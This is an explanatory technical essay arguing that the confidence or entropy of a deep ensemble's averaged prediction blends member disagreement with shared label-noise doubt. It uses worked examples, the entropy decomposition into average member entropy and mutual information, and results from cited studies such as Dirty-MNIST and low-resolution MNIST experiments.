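# Why the averaged prediction of a deep ensemble is a weak indicator of epistemic uncertainty

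## Deep ensembles, averaged predictions and two kinds of uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task and data and whose predictions are averaged. The members differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the training data, but they learn somewhat different functions, and their average is usually more accurate than the prediction of a single network. Users also treat the average as a measure of uncertainty, and consider a prediction unsafe when its probability is spread over several answers. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for quantifying uncertainty. They add that an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as one network, and that its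 advantage narrows once the single members are properly calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

An ensemble's prediction can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous, so that no amount of further training would settle the answer, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. People who receive an uncertain prediction will often want to act differently in the two cases, but they may not be able to tell which case they are in from the averaged prediction alone.

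### From one network to an average

A classifier takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and chooses among $C$ classes. Its last layer produces one raw number $z_c$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(z_k)}.$$

The results are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. This loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that on average it is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the labels. If 70% of annotators would label a certain kind of photograph "desk" and the other 30% "monitor", the best output is 0.7 for "desk" and 0.3 for "monitor", and a network that put all its probability on "desk" would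 have a higher average loss.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard recipe for a deep ensemble. $M$ networks of the same design, with $M = 5$ recommended by default, are each trained on the whole training set, with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling supplied enough variety. Their recipe also had an optional step, extra training on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss, which later definitions of a deep ensemble leave out.

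Write $p_c^m(x)$ for the probability that member $m$ gives class $c$ on input $x$. The averaged prediction is then

$$\bar p_c(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_c^m(x).$$

For example, the three members of an ensemble might output (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.45, 0.15) over three classes. The averaged prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so the ensemble predicts class one, although the third member predicts class two.

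### Why people read the average as Bayesian

The training data seldom single out one setting of the weights. Many settings fit about equally well and differ on new inputs. A Bayesian therefore declines to bet on one of them and works with the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, which expresses how probable each setting of the weights $w$ is in light of the data $\mathcal{D}$. The prediction for a new input is the average over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

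$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

This is Bayesian model averaging, or BMA. Ordinary training of a single network amounts to replacing the posterior with a spike at one parameter setting. For a large network nobody can compute the integral exactly, so the usual approach is to draw several settings from the posterior and take the unweighted mean of their predictions. That mean has the same form as the ensemble average above, so if the members count as draws from the posterior, the averaged prediction is an approximate BMA.

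Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that BMA assumes one hypothesis in the set is true and shifts its weight towards that hypothesis as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is true. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, replied that this contrast holds for some ensembles but not for deep ones. The members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and one dataset, so with enough data they would converge on a single explanation, just as a posterior does.

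Their other argument concerned the quality of the approximation. The good weight settings of a large network lie in many separate regions, or basins. Networks from the same basin make nearly the same predictions, so a second one adds little to the average, while networks from different basins can differ a good deal. The methods then called Bayesian mostly explored one basin thoroughly, whereas independent training runs tend to land in different basins. On a small regression problem, 200 chains of a slow but faithful sampling method gave a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than a single-basin method, which was extremely overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data.

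The experiment used fifty members, ten times the usual number, on a toy problem. Wilson and Izmailov aimed for an accurate average and said explicitly that reaching it does not require true samples from the posterior. Their argument leaves open how much anyone can infer from the differences among five members, which is still disputed. The Bayesian reading nevertheless took hold, and many papers now use "BMA" as a name for the averaged prediction.

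### Two scores from one average

Two numbers are in common use for turning the averaged prediction into a measure of doubt. One is the confidence of the average, its largest class probability:

$$\max_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_c^m(x).$$

It runs from $1/C$ to 1, and a low value means "uncertain". The other is the entropy of the average,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c(x)\,\log \bar p_c(x),$$

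which runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log C$, when all classes have the same. Here a high value means "uncertain". In the example with three members the confidence is 0.7 and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.80 out of a possible 1.10. The two usually rank inputs alike, but not always, since confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Averages of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) have the same confidence and entropies of 0.61 and 0.82. What unites them is that anyone can compute either one from the averaged prediction without ever having seen the members. Both are therefore averaged scores.

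Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used both the entropy and the confidence of the averaged prediction from the start. They trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then fed them images of letters, for which no answer could be right. As the number of members grew, the entropy of the average stayed low on digits and rose on letters. They also plotted entropy and confidence for an ensemble trained only on breeds of dog, using images of dogs and of other objects. Larger ensembles were again less certain about the other objects. They computed how far the members disagreed too, but used it only to pick out images to look at. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

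### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and it remains no matter how many examples of the same kind one collects. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of handwriting in which a 1 and a 7 look the same. Seeing a million such digits would not help a reader tell which number the writer meant.

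Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and that suitable further data would remove. The textbook's example is a self-driving car trained mostly on daytime videos and then used at night. The car's network can be uncertain even when the road is unambiguous, because it was trained on too little night-time footage, and more of it would help.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty by how they respond to new training data. Epistemic uncertainty is high at a new input and falls once the input is added to the training set and the model is updated, whereas aleatoric uncertainty stays the same. The paper adds that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs, those that come from the same source as the training data. An input that this source would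 never produce has no true label frequencies.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features chosen. For example, a ship in a tiny, coarse photograph may be unrecognisable however many such photographs the network learns from, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric, but a sharper camera would remove it. The distinction is still clear enough to work with when the kind of input and the set of labels are fixed.

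### How researchers test an epistemic score

No dataset labels each image with its true epistemic uncertainty, so researchers test uncertainty scores indirectly. They mix in-distribution inputs with out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, which come from another source, and check whether the score separates them. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, declare an input OOD if its uncertainty score reaches a threshold. Their OOD inputs belong to classes that the network has no label for, so any prediction on them is wrong. Other studies also count degraded or altered images of familiar classes as OOD.

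AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input as more uncertain than a random in-distribution one. It covers all thresholds, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while 1 is perfect. AUROC varies widely with the choice of OOD data. In the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, the entropy of the averaged prediction had an AUROC of 0.977 for five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. The AUROC was only 0.512 for three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with OOD images picked because a trained network had classified them confidently.

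The false positive rate at 95% true positives measures performance at a single threshold. When in-distribution inputs are the positive class, as they commonly are, the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of them are classified as in-distribution. The rate is the share of OOD inputs that are also classified as in-distribution, so lower is better. A score with a fairly good AUROC can still misclassify a large share of OOD inputs at this threshold, which is why many papers report both metrics.

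Whether an input is OOD depends only on its source, but epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model, which may generalise well to some inputs from a new source. OOD detection is therefore only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, though a reasonable one, because that uncertainty should generally be higher on unfamiliar inputs.

### The case against the averaged score

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (September 2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues proposed a way to train ensembles whose members disagree more, and they wanted an OOD score that would benefit from this disagreement. Their baseline was the confidence of the averaged prediction (BMA), which they considered strong but criticized for two reasons. The average is taken over the member index $m$, so the score makes no direct use of the differences among members. Members also learn to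 imitate the true distribution of labels, so their largest probabilities are small on training samples with high aleatoric uncertainty. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore concluded that BMA is "not a reliable indicator of epistemic uncertainty".

These two reasons are independent. Averaging loses the member index by simple arithmetic, for any ensemble on any data. The point about noisy samples concerns training, applies equally to a single network, and depends on how much noise the dataset contains. Neither reason alone quite establishes that the averaged score is an unreliable indicator of epistemic uncertainty in practice. A score that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can still track the epistemic part well if the aleatoric part hardly varies from input to input.

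Mukhoti and colleagues had raised this concern three years earlier. They reviewed ten papers from 2016 to 2020 that used confidence or entropy to detect OOD inputs, and reported that none had examined whether the score might fail to distinguish ambiguous familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Their list was not exhaustive, and six of the ten papers dealt with the output of a single network. Of the four that used averaged predictions, two had also tried mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement between members. Mukhoti and colleagues explained the omission by noting that the usual benchmarks are curated and contain few ambiguous images, and that the entropy of the average is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is known to be low.

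## How averaging blends disagreement with shared doubt

An averaged score depends only on the averaged prediction, so two ensembles with the same average on an input get the same score, even if their members' predictions differ widely. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the predictions of five members contain 4,995 free numbers per image (999 each, since probabilities sum to one), but their average contains only 999.

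Suppose that five members classify photographs as "cat" or "dog". On input 1, every member outputs (0.6, 0.4). On input 2, three members output (1, 0) and the other two output (0, 1). The averaged prediction is (0.6, 0.4) both times, so the confidence of the average is 0.6 both times, and so is the entropy:

$$H(\bar p) = -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The maximum for two classes is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. No threshold on either score can separate the two photographs. Yet on input 1 the members share one mild preference, as they might if the photograph were blurred and 60% of such blurs were cats. On input 2 each member is certain, and they contradict one another.

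In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the two situations to consulting several doctors. The doctors may all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or each may give a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others. A patient would be right to feel uncertain either way, but might do different things next. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) make the same objection to the entropy of the average, a measure they took from earlier work. This entropy is the same whether the members disagree very confidently or are all equally unconfident. They propose instead measuring the members' squared distance from the average, which is zero on input 1 and positive on input 2.

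If disagreement between members is the sign of ignorance, scores computed from the averaged prediction can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose all five members output (0.5, 0.5) on input 3. The confidence is then 0.5 and the entropy 0.693, so both scores rank input 3 as more uncertain than input 2, even though the members agree perfectly on input 3.

Recalibrating the average does not separate disagreement from shared doubt. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the log-probabilities by a constant and renormalises, which makes every prediction flatter or sharper. Inputs 1 and 2 have the same average, so they still match after scaling. Heiss and colleagues therefore adjust the members before averaging, using two constants. One sets the temperature of every member, and the other stretches or shrinks the distance between the members' raw outputs and their mean. Stretching has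 no effect on input 1, where the members coincide, but it changes the average where they differ. In text classification experiments, the method lowered cross-entropy loss by up to 15% relative to existing calibration methods. Its output is still a single averaged prediction, so a reader cannot tell how much of the doubt comes from disagreement and how much is shared, even if the method weights the two better.

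### Splitting the entropy of the average

Anyone who has the members' separate predictions can recover what the average omits. Start from the definition of the entropy and replace the $\bar p_c$ in front of the logarithm with the mean that it stands for:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c}\bar p_c\log\bar p_c = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{c}p_c^m\log\bar p_c.$$

Now write $\log\bar p_c$ as $\log p_c^m - \log(p_c^m/\bar p_c)$ and collect terms:

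$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p^m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{c}p_c^m\log\frac{p_c^m}{\bar p_c}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Terms with $p_c^m = 0$ count as zero. For each member, the inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of that member's prediction from the average. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore the mean KL divergence of the members' predictions from their average.

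If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its prediction, someone who doesn't know which member we picked faces an uncertainty of $H(\bar p)$ about the label, while someone who does know faces, on average, only the average member entropy. The difference is the information that the member's identity gives about the label, hence the name. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes it as the reduction in label uncertainty from knowing the model's parameters. It is also called the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence.

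On input 2, the three members that predicted "cat" each have a divergence of $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.511$ from the average, and the two that predicted "dog" each have a divergence of $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.916$. The mean over all five is 0.673, which equals the entropy of the average, so all of that entropy comes from disagreement. The average for input 1 has the same entropy, but none of it comes from disagreement.

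| | Confidence of the average | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: all five (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Input 2: three (1, 0), two (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Input 3: all five (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Real predictions usually fall between these extremes. For the three members in the introduction's example, the entropy of the average is 0.80 nats, of which 0.68 is average member entropy and 0.12 is mutual information. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) expresses disagreement as the fraction of the total that is mutual information. Here that fraction is 15%, even though one of the three members prefers a different class.

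Researchers commonly treat the average member entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) says that the total entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, "conflates" the two. A theorem of Jain and Bates gives some support to the epistemic reading. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true label frequencies, and several technical conditions hold, then mutual information under the exact Bayesian posterior shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number $n$ of training examples grows. The average member entropy instead approaches the entropy of the true label frequencies. The total entropy therefore approaches that same value, and it stays high on a truly ambiguous input however much data is added.

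The theorem also gives an idea of scale. For two classes, the leading term of the mutual information is

$$\frac{v}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of one class and $v$ is the variance of the probability that the model gives it. If the predictions scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, this comes to 0.02 nats, about 3% of an entropy of 0.69. On ambiguous inputs a moderate amount of disagreement therefore hardly shows in the total, and a small change in the members' own doubt can outweigh it.

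### How large the disagreement can be

Mutual information cannot be negative, because KL divergences cannot be negative. It is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It cannot exceed the entropy of the average, because the average member entropy cannot be negative. The two are equal when each member puts all its probability on a single class, as on input 2.

A further limit depends on the size of the ensemble. Each member contributes a share $1/M$ of the average, so $\bar p_c$ is at least $p_c^m/M$, the ratio $p_c^m/\bar p_c$ is at most $M$, and no member's divergence can exceed $\log M$. Altogether,

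$$0 \le \text{mutual information} \le \min\{H(\bar p),\ \log M\}.$$

Disagreement among $M$ members reaches its limit of $\log M$ only if no two members give any probability to the same class, which requires at least as many classes as members. For five members the limit is 1.61 nats, but they cannot get near it with only two classes, where the three-to-two split of input 2 is the most they can disagree.

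These bounds make the averaged score informative in one direction. If the entropy of the average is 0.1, mutual information is at most 0.1. Confidence works similarly. When five members have an average of 0.95 for some class, their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.25, so none of them gives that class less than 0.75 and all five predict it. An averaged score that indicates little uncertainty therefore rules out serious disagreement. (It does not rule out ignorance, since all the members may be confidently wrong together.)

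A high uncertainty score does not identify the cause of the uncertainty. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) gives two possible causes: the members may be fairly certain but favour different classes, so that averaging flattens the result, or each member's own distribution may already be flat. An entropy of 0.673 over two classes is compatible with any mutual information from 0 to 0.673.

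When there are many more classes than members, the $\log M$ limit slightly narrows the range of how much entropy can come from disagreement. Entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.91 nats, but disagreement among five members can account for at most 1.61 of them. If the entropy of the average is 4 nats, at least 2.39 must come from doubt within the members. The highest entropies on such a task are therefore mostly shared doubt, and the inputs that produce them may not be the ones on which the members disagree most.

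### The same problem for beliefs in general

The dependence on the mean also holds for large ensembles. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) uses a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class distributions. For a coin, it describes how plausible each possible bias is. An ensemble is a finite sample from such a distribution, and the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction estimates the entropy of the distribution's mean.

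Wimmer and colleagues set out requirements for a sensible measure of total uncertainty, one of which is that it should rise when a belief spreads out further around an unchanged mean. Their Proposition 1 states that entropy fails the strict form of this requirement because it depends on the belief only through the mean. Suppose one person considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, while a second knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Both expect heads with probability 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit for each (using base-2 logarithms). A third person, who considers every bias from 0.45 to 0.85 equally likely, has a mean of 0.65 and a total entropy of only 0.93 bits. By this measure, the third person is less uncertain than the second, who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities.

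The decomposition distinguishes the first two beliefs. The uniform belief has 0.72 bits of average entropy and 0.28 bits of mutual information, while the belief in a coin with two identical sides has 0 bits and 1 bit, respectively. Wimmer and colleagues dispute that mutual information measures ignorance properly, but their objection does not make the averaged score a better measure.

They also concede that the uncertainty about the outcome may be considered the same in both cases. This is correct for a bet on a single toss, where the averaged prediction is all the bettor needs. But after one toss, the beliefs lead to different predictions. If the first toss lands heads, the person who believed the coin was two-headed or two-tailed knows the result of every later toss, and the entropy of the next one drops from 1 bit to 0. Under the uniform belief, the probability of heads rises to 2/3 and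 the entropy falls only to 0.92 bits. For someone who knew from the start that the coin was fair, the entropy stays at 1 bit. All three had the same average before the toss, so the average alone does not determine how much of the uncertainty further data would remove.

Real ensembles also have a sampling problem. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the usual five to ten members represent a second-order distribution only coarsely, and that this harms the estimate of epistemic uncertainty most. Suppose five members are independent draws from a belief that a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. All five would land on the same side one time in sixteen. Mutual information and the entropy of the average would then both be zero, despite the uncertainty about which coin it is.

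### Why disagreement still raises the averaged score

Averaging over the member index can leave some trace of disagreement, although the objection of Rubinstein and colleagues can sound as if disagreement cancelled completely. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, goes further and argues that averaging may dilute the uncertainty present in the individual models. One example in the thesis uses 100 predictions sampled from a Bayesian neural network for a photograph of an airplane. Most of them strongly favoured "automobile", one gave "airplane" a probability of about 0.34, and the average favoured "automobile".

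For entropy, the effect on the amount of uncertainty is the reverse. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies, and the gap is the mutual information in the decomposition. On input 2 no member is uncertain, so the average's 0.673 nats come entirely from disagreement. Similarly, the confidence of the average is never above the members' mean confidence. On input 2 each member's confidence is 1, but the average's is 0.6. Confidence is less sensitive to disagreement than entropy, however. If all members favour the same class but to different degrees, the confidence of the average equals their mean confidence, while its entropy still exceeds their mean entropy.

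Manchingal is right that one dissenter among a hundred members has little effect. If one member in five is certain of "dog" and the rest are certain of "cat", the entropy of the average is 0.50 nats. With one dissenter in a hundred, it is 0.056. Every member is certain in both cases, so mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement, equals the entropy of the average. The dissenter's effect shrinks as the ensemble grows because both measures give each of the $M$ members a weight of $1/M$.

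Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use a better word when they write that disagreement gets "absorbed" into the entropy of the average. Someone who intends to deploy only one member of an ensemble does not know which of several plausible models will make the predictions, so disagreement between them is naturally epistemic. If they instead deploy the whole ensemble as a single predictor, they have no such choice to make, and by the usual convention all of that predictor's entropy counts as aleatoric. The total entropy is the same in both cases. Alamri and colleagues conclude that no formula is epistemic in itself, and that the label depends on what one treats as the predictor. This is a fair point about names, but a user who wants to know whether more training data would help still needs disagreement separated from the rest of the total.

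How much harm the blending does depends on how the terms vary across inputs. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the difference in the entropy of the average is

$$H_a - H_b = (A_a - A_b) + (I_a - I_b),$$

with $A$ for average member entropy and $I$ for mutual information. The averaged score ranks the two inputs by disagreement if the members' own entropies are about equal, and also if the members are individually less sure wherever they disagree more, as may well happen on unfamiliar inputs. The order is wrong only when the members are more doubtful on the input where they agree better, and by a margin larger than the difference in disagreement. Familiar but ambiguous inputs are the obvious candidates, so a good deal depends on how unsure the members become on inputs whose training labels were noisy.

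## How noisy training labels lower every member's confidence

Where training labels conflict, training pushes every member of an ensemble towards the same reduced confidence. This effect follows from the loss function, and it is the second of the two reasons Rubinstein and colleagues gave against the averaged score.

Suppose a training set contains many blurred photographs of one kind, and annotators called 60% of them "cat" and 40% "dog". Write $\pi$ for these label frequencies and $q$ for a member's output on such a photograph. The expected cross-entropy loss is

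$$L(q) = -\sum_c \pi_c \log q_c = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the labels, which the network cannot change. The second term is zero only if $q = \pi$, so the lowest possible loss is 0.673 nats, at an output of (0.6, 0.4). An output of (0.9, 0.1) would give an average loss of 0.984 nats, and (0.99, 0.01) would give 1.848 nats.

During training, the gradient from each example labelled "cat" raises the logit for "cat" in proportion to $1-q$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of "cat", and the gradient from each example labelled "dog" lowers it in proportion to $q$. If 60% of the labels are "cat" and 40% are "dog", these effects cancel when $0.6(1-q) = 0.4q$, which gives $q = 0.6$.

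Every member minimises this same loss on the same labels, so each ends up near 0.6 whatever its random initialisation. Their average is therefore also near 0.6, however many members there are. Adding blurred photographs to the training set does not change this. An estimate of the share of cats, $p$, from $n$ labels has a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$. With that variance, the leading term that Jain and Bates derived for mutual information is $1/(2n)$. That is 0.005 nats after 100 labels and 0.00005 after 10,000, while the entropy of the average stays at 0.673. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) concludes from this contrast that modelling noise will matter more as datasets grow. By the same reasoning, noise should make up a growing share of the averaged score on familiar inputs.

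Careless labelling lowers confidence in the same way as real ambiguity. If annotators mislabelled 40% of a set of sharp cat photographs as dogs, the best output for those photographs would be a 0.6 probability of "cat". Mistakes at a constant rate lower the confidence on all clear, familiar inputs by about the same amount, so they barely change how those inputs rank by confidence. Noise that varies from input to input disrupts this ranking more, because it lowers the confidence on some familiar inputs and not on others.

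The problem remains even with better noise models. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021) describes an ImageNet ensemble whose members each have an extra layer for input-dependent noise. This ensemble had the best accuracy, likelihood and calibration of the methods compared. But a member that models the noise well outputs 0.6 where the noise warrants it, so the averaged score reflects the noise more accurately.

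### How a familiar input comes to look less certain than an unfamiliar one

The blurred photograph is input 1 from the earlier example, where all five members output (0.6, 0.4). Now take input 4, an animal unlike anything in the training data. Four members output (0.95, 0.05) and the fifth outputs (0.05, 0.95). The average is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.95 + 0.05}{5} = 0.77$$

for "cat" and 0.23 for "dog".

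| | Confidence of the average | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: familiar, noisy labels | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Input 4: unfamiliar | 0.77 | 0.539 | 0.199 | 0.341 |

Both averaged scores rank the familiar photograph as more uncertain. If a user sends every prediction with a confidence below 0.7 to a human, the human gets the blurred cat, even though training on more photographs like it would not reduce the uncertainty, and the strange animal is accepted as a cat. Mutual information correctly ranks the strange animal above the blurred cat in epistemic uncertainty.

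The reversal happens only if more than 23% of the labels on the familiar photographs disagree with the majority, which pushes the confidence on input 1 below that on input 4. If only 10% disagreed, the confidence on input 1 would be 0.9 and the order would be correct. The reversal also depends on how the members split on the unfamiliar input. If they split three against two, the average for input 4 would be 0.59 and the averaged score would get the order right, though only just.

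### Members that memorise the noise

The derivation assumed that a network treats all the blurred photographs alike. But each photograph usually appears in the training set with a single label, and a network with enough capacity can tell the photographs apart. It can then bring its training loss close to zero by giving nearly all the probability to each photograph's recorded label, right or wrong. An ensemble member that does this is confident on noisy training points, so the argument for 0.6 fails there.

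Users mostly care about new photographs. A new blurred photograph may lie close to many memorised ones, 60% of them labelled "cat" and 40% "dog". The boundary between these memorised points is poorly constrained by the data, so it may differ between members. Three members might then be certain of "cat" and two certain of "dog", as on input 2. The averaged score would be unchanged, but mutual information would count the noise as epistemic uncertainty. Alternatively, the members may be similar enough to interpolate between these points in the same way. They would then all confidently predict "cat", and neither score would reflect the noise.

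An experiment by Wimmer and colleagues comes closer to the second outcome. They varied the capacity of the members on a problem with two input features and four classes, using a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and an ensemble of small neural networks. As they allowed deeper trees or more hidden units, the average member entropy fell considerably, while mutual information hardly changed and accuracy stayed fairly stable. Part of the fall corrected underconfidence in the shallowest trees. The experiment shows that an ensemble's estimate of the noise depends on the capacity of its members as well as on the data, though it does not show members memorising wrong labels.

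Early stopping reduces memorisation. The developer holds back some labelled data and ends training once the loss on these data stops improving. The held-back labels are noisy too, but memorising the training labels does not help predict them. A network that outputs 0.99 on new blurred photographs has an expected loss of 1.85 nats instead of 0.67, so the held-back loss tends to rise as memorisation sets in. In their image experiments, Wimmer and colleagues held back 10% of the training data and stopped after five passes without improvement, so the members they studied had limited opportunity to memorise.

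Temperature scaling also uses held-out labels, but only after training, to adjust a single constant. It can lower the average confidence to match the average accuracy. But if a network assigns 99% confidence to its predictions for blurred and sharp photographs alike, its confidence in both will still be equal after scaling.

Too much regularisation, which is pressure on the network to learn a simple function, causes the opposite error. According to Heiss and colleagues, ensembles then usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In their one-dimensional toy example, the members learn the true class probabilities quite precisely where training data are dense, between about −7 and 7, though they are slightly underconfident there. Outside that range they disagree more, but not enough. Raising the temperature of the averaged prediction would worsen the underconfidence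 on familiar inputs, and lowering it would worsen the overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

### Ensembles trained on noisy data

Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on points along a line, each labelled 0 or 1, with noisy labels and missing data in different places. Both labels occurred within half a unit of −4 and of 4, and the interval from −2 to 2 lay outside the training distribution. Each network's entropy was reliably high in the two ambiguous stretches. Between −2 and 2 the networks disagreed, and the entropy of any one of them could be high, low or in between. The ensemble's mutual information was high only between −2 and 2, but the entropy of its averaged prediction was high both there and in the ambiguous stretches. Trained networks can therefore produce the pattern seen in inputs 1 and 4, although this one-dimensional, two-label example doesn't show how often that happens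 with photographs.

Wimmer and colleagues ran image experiments that give a better sense of the size of the effect. They reduced the resolution of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained ensembles of ten small convolutional networks. At 10% of the original resolution, a digit has only 3×3 pixels, so images with different labels often look the same. The entropies below are averaged over the test images and scaled so that the maximum is 1.

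| Resolution | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0079 | 0.0046 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 0.0093 | 0.0059 | 0.0035 |
| 25% | 0.0537 | 0.0423 | 0.0114 |
| 10% | 0.5413 | 0.5292 | 0.0121 |
| 5% | 0.7672 | 0.7615 | 0.0056 |

The entropy of the averaged prediction rose almost a hundredfold between the highest and lowest image resolutions. Mutual information stayed below four times its starting value and had fallen from its peak by the lowest resolution. At that resolution, the average entropy of the members' individual predictions made up 99% of the entropy of the averaged prediction.

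Wimmer and colleagues expected mutual information to rise somewhat with the noise, since class boundaries become harder to learn, and they consider it a weakness of the measure that it stayed flat. But the networks may have had little epistemic uncertainty left, because they trained on tens of thousands of images with only a handful of pixels each. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty. In either case, the averaged score rose because the images lost detail.

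They also tested wrong labels directly, by randomly changing the class of 1% to 75% of the examples in the two-feature problem. The average member entropy rose with the noise for both kinds of ensemble, though only moderately for the random forest, even at 75%. Mutual information rose slightly for the forest and stayed extremely low for the neural networks at every noise level. Each of these networks had one hidden layer of ten units and 74 parameters in total, too few to memorise thousands of random labels. The networks were also trained on resampled data, unlike the members of a deep ensemble. The result fits the cross-entropy argument, but the argument's main condition was almost certain to hold in this setting.

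Ensemble members can all be uncertain even when the training labels are not noisy. In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues trained a deep ensemble to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, with clearly separated classes and no doubtful labels, and then showed it rectangles that were closer and closer to squares. The ensemble's growing uncertainty was measured as mainly aleatoric, roughly as the experimenters had expected.

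*Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) reports that an ensemble's predictive uncertainty is very effective at finding wrongly labelled images, across several datasets and kinds of noise. The paper combined the ensemble with MC dropout, which produces varied predictions from a single network by switching off random units. Sensitivity to label errors is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it makes unfamiliar inputs harder to find with the same score.

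### Ambiguous digits as familiar inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues created Dirty-MNIST to test detection on data less tidy than the usual benchmarks. Half of it is ordinary MNIST, and the other half is artificial digits that could be read in more than one way. They made these digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. They mixed the codes of two different digits, decoded the mixture, and gave the resulting image several labels drawn at random from the class probabilities of an existing MNIST ensemble. The dataset has 120,000 training images and 20,000 test images.

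Dirty-MNIST contains images with several different labels. Even a very large network cannot remove this uncertainty by memorising the data, because it cannot give two labels of the same image both a probability near 1. The dataset therefore satisfies the condition of the cross-entropy argument by design, unlike ordinary datasets with one label per image.

The researchers trained three single networks of different designs on Dirty-MNIST and tested how well their entropy separated its test images from Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing. The AUROCs were 0.842, 0.840 and 0.830. All three networks were well calibrated on the digits, with confidence and accuracy differing by a little over two percentage points on average, so they had learned the ambiguity properly. But their entropies on clothing overlapped heavily with those on the ambiguous digits.

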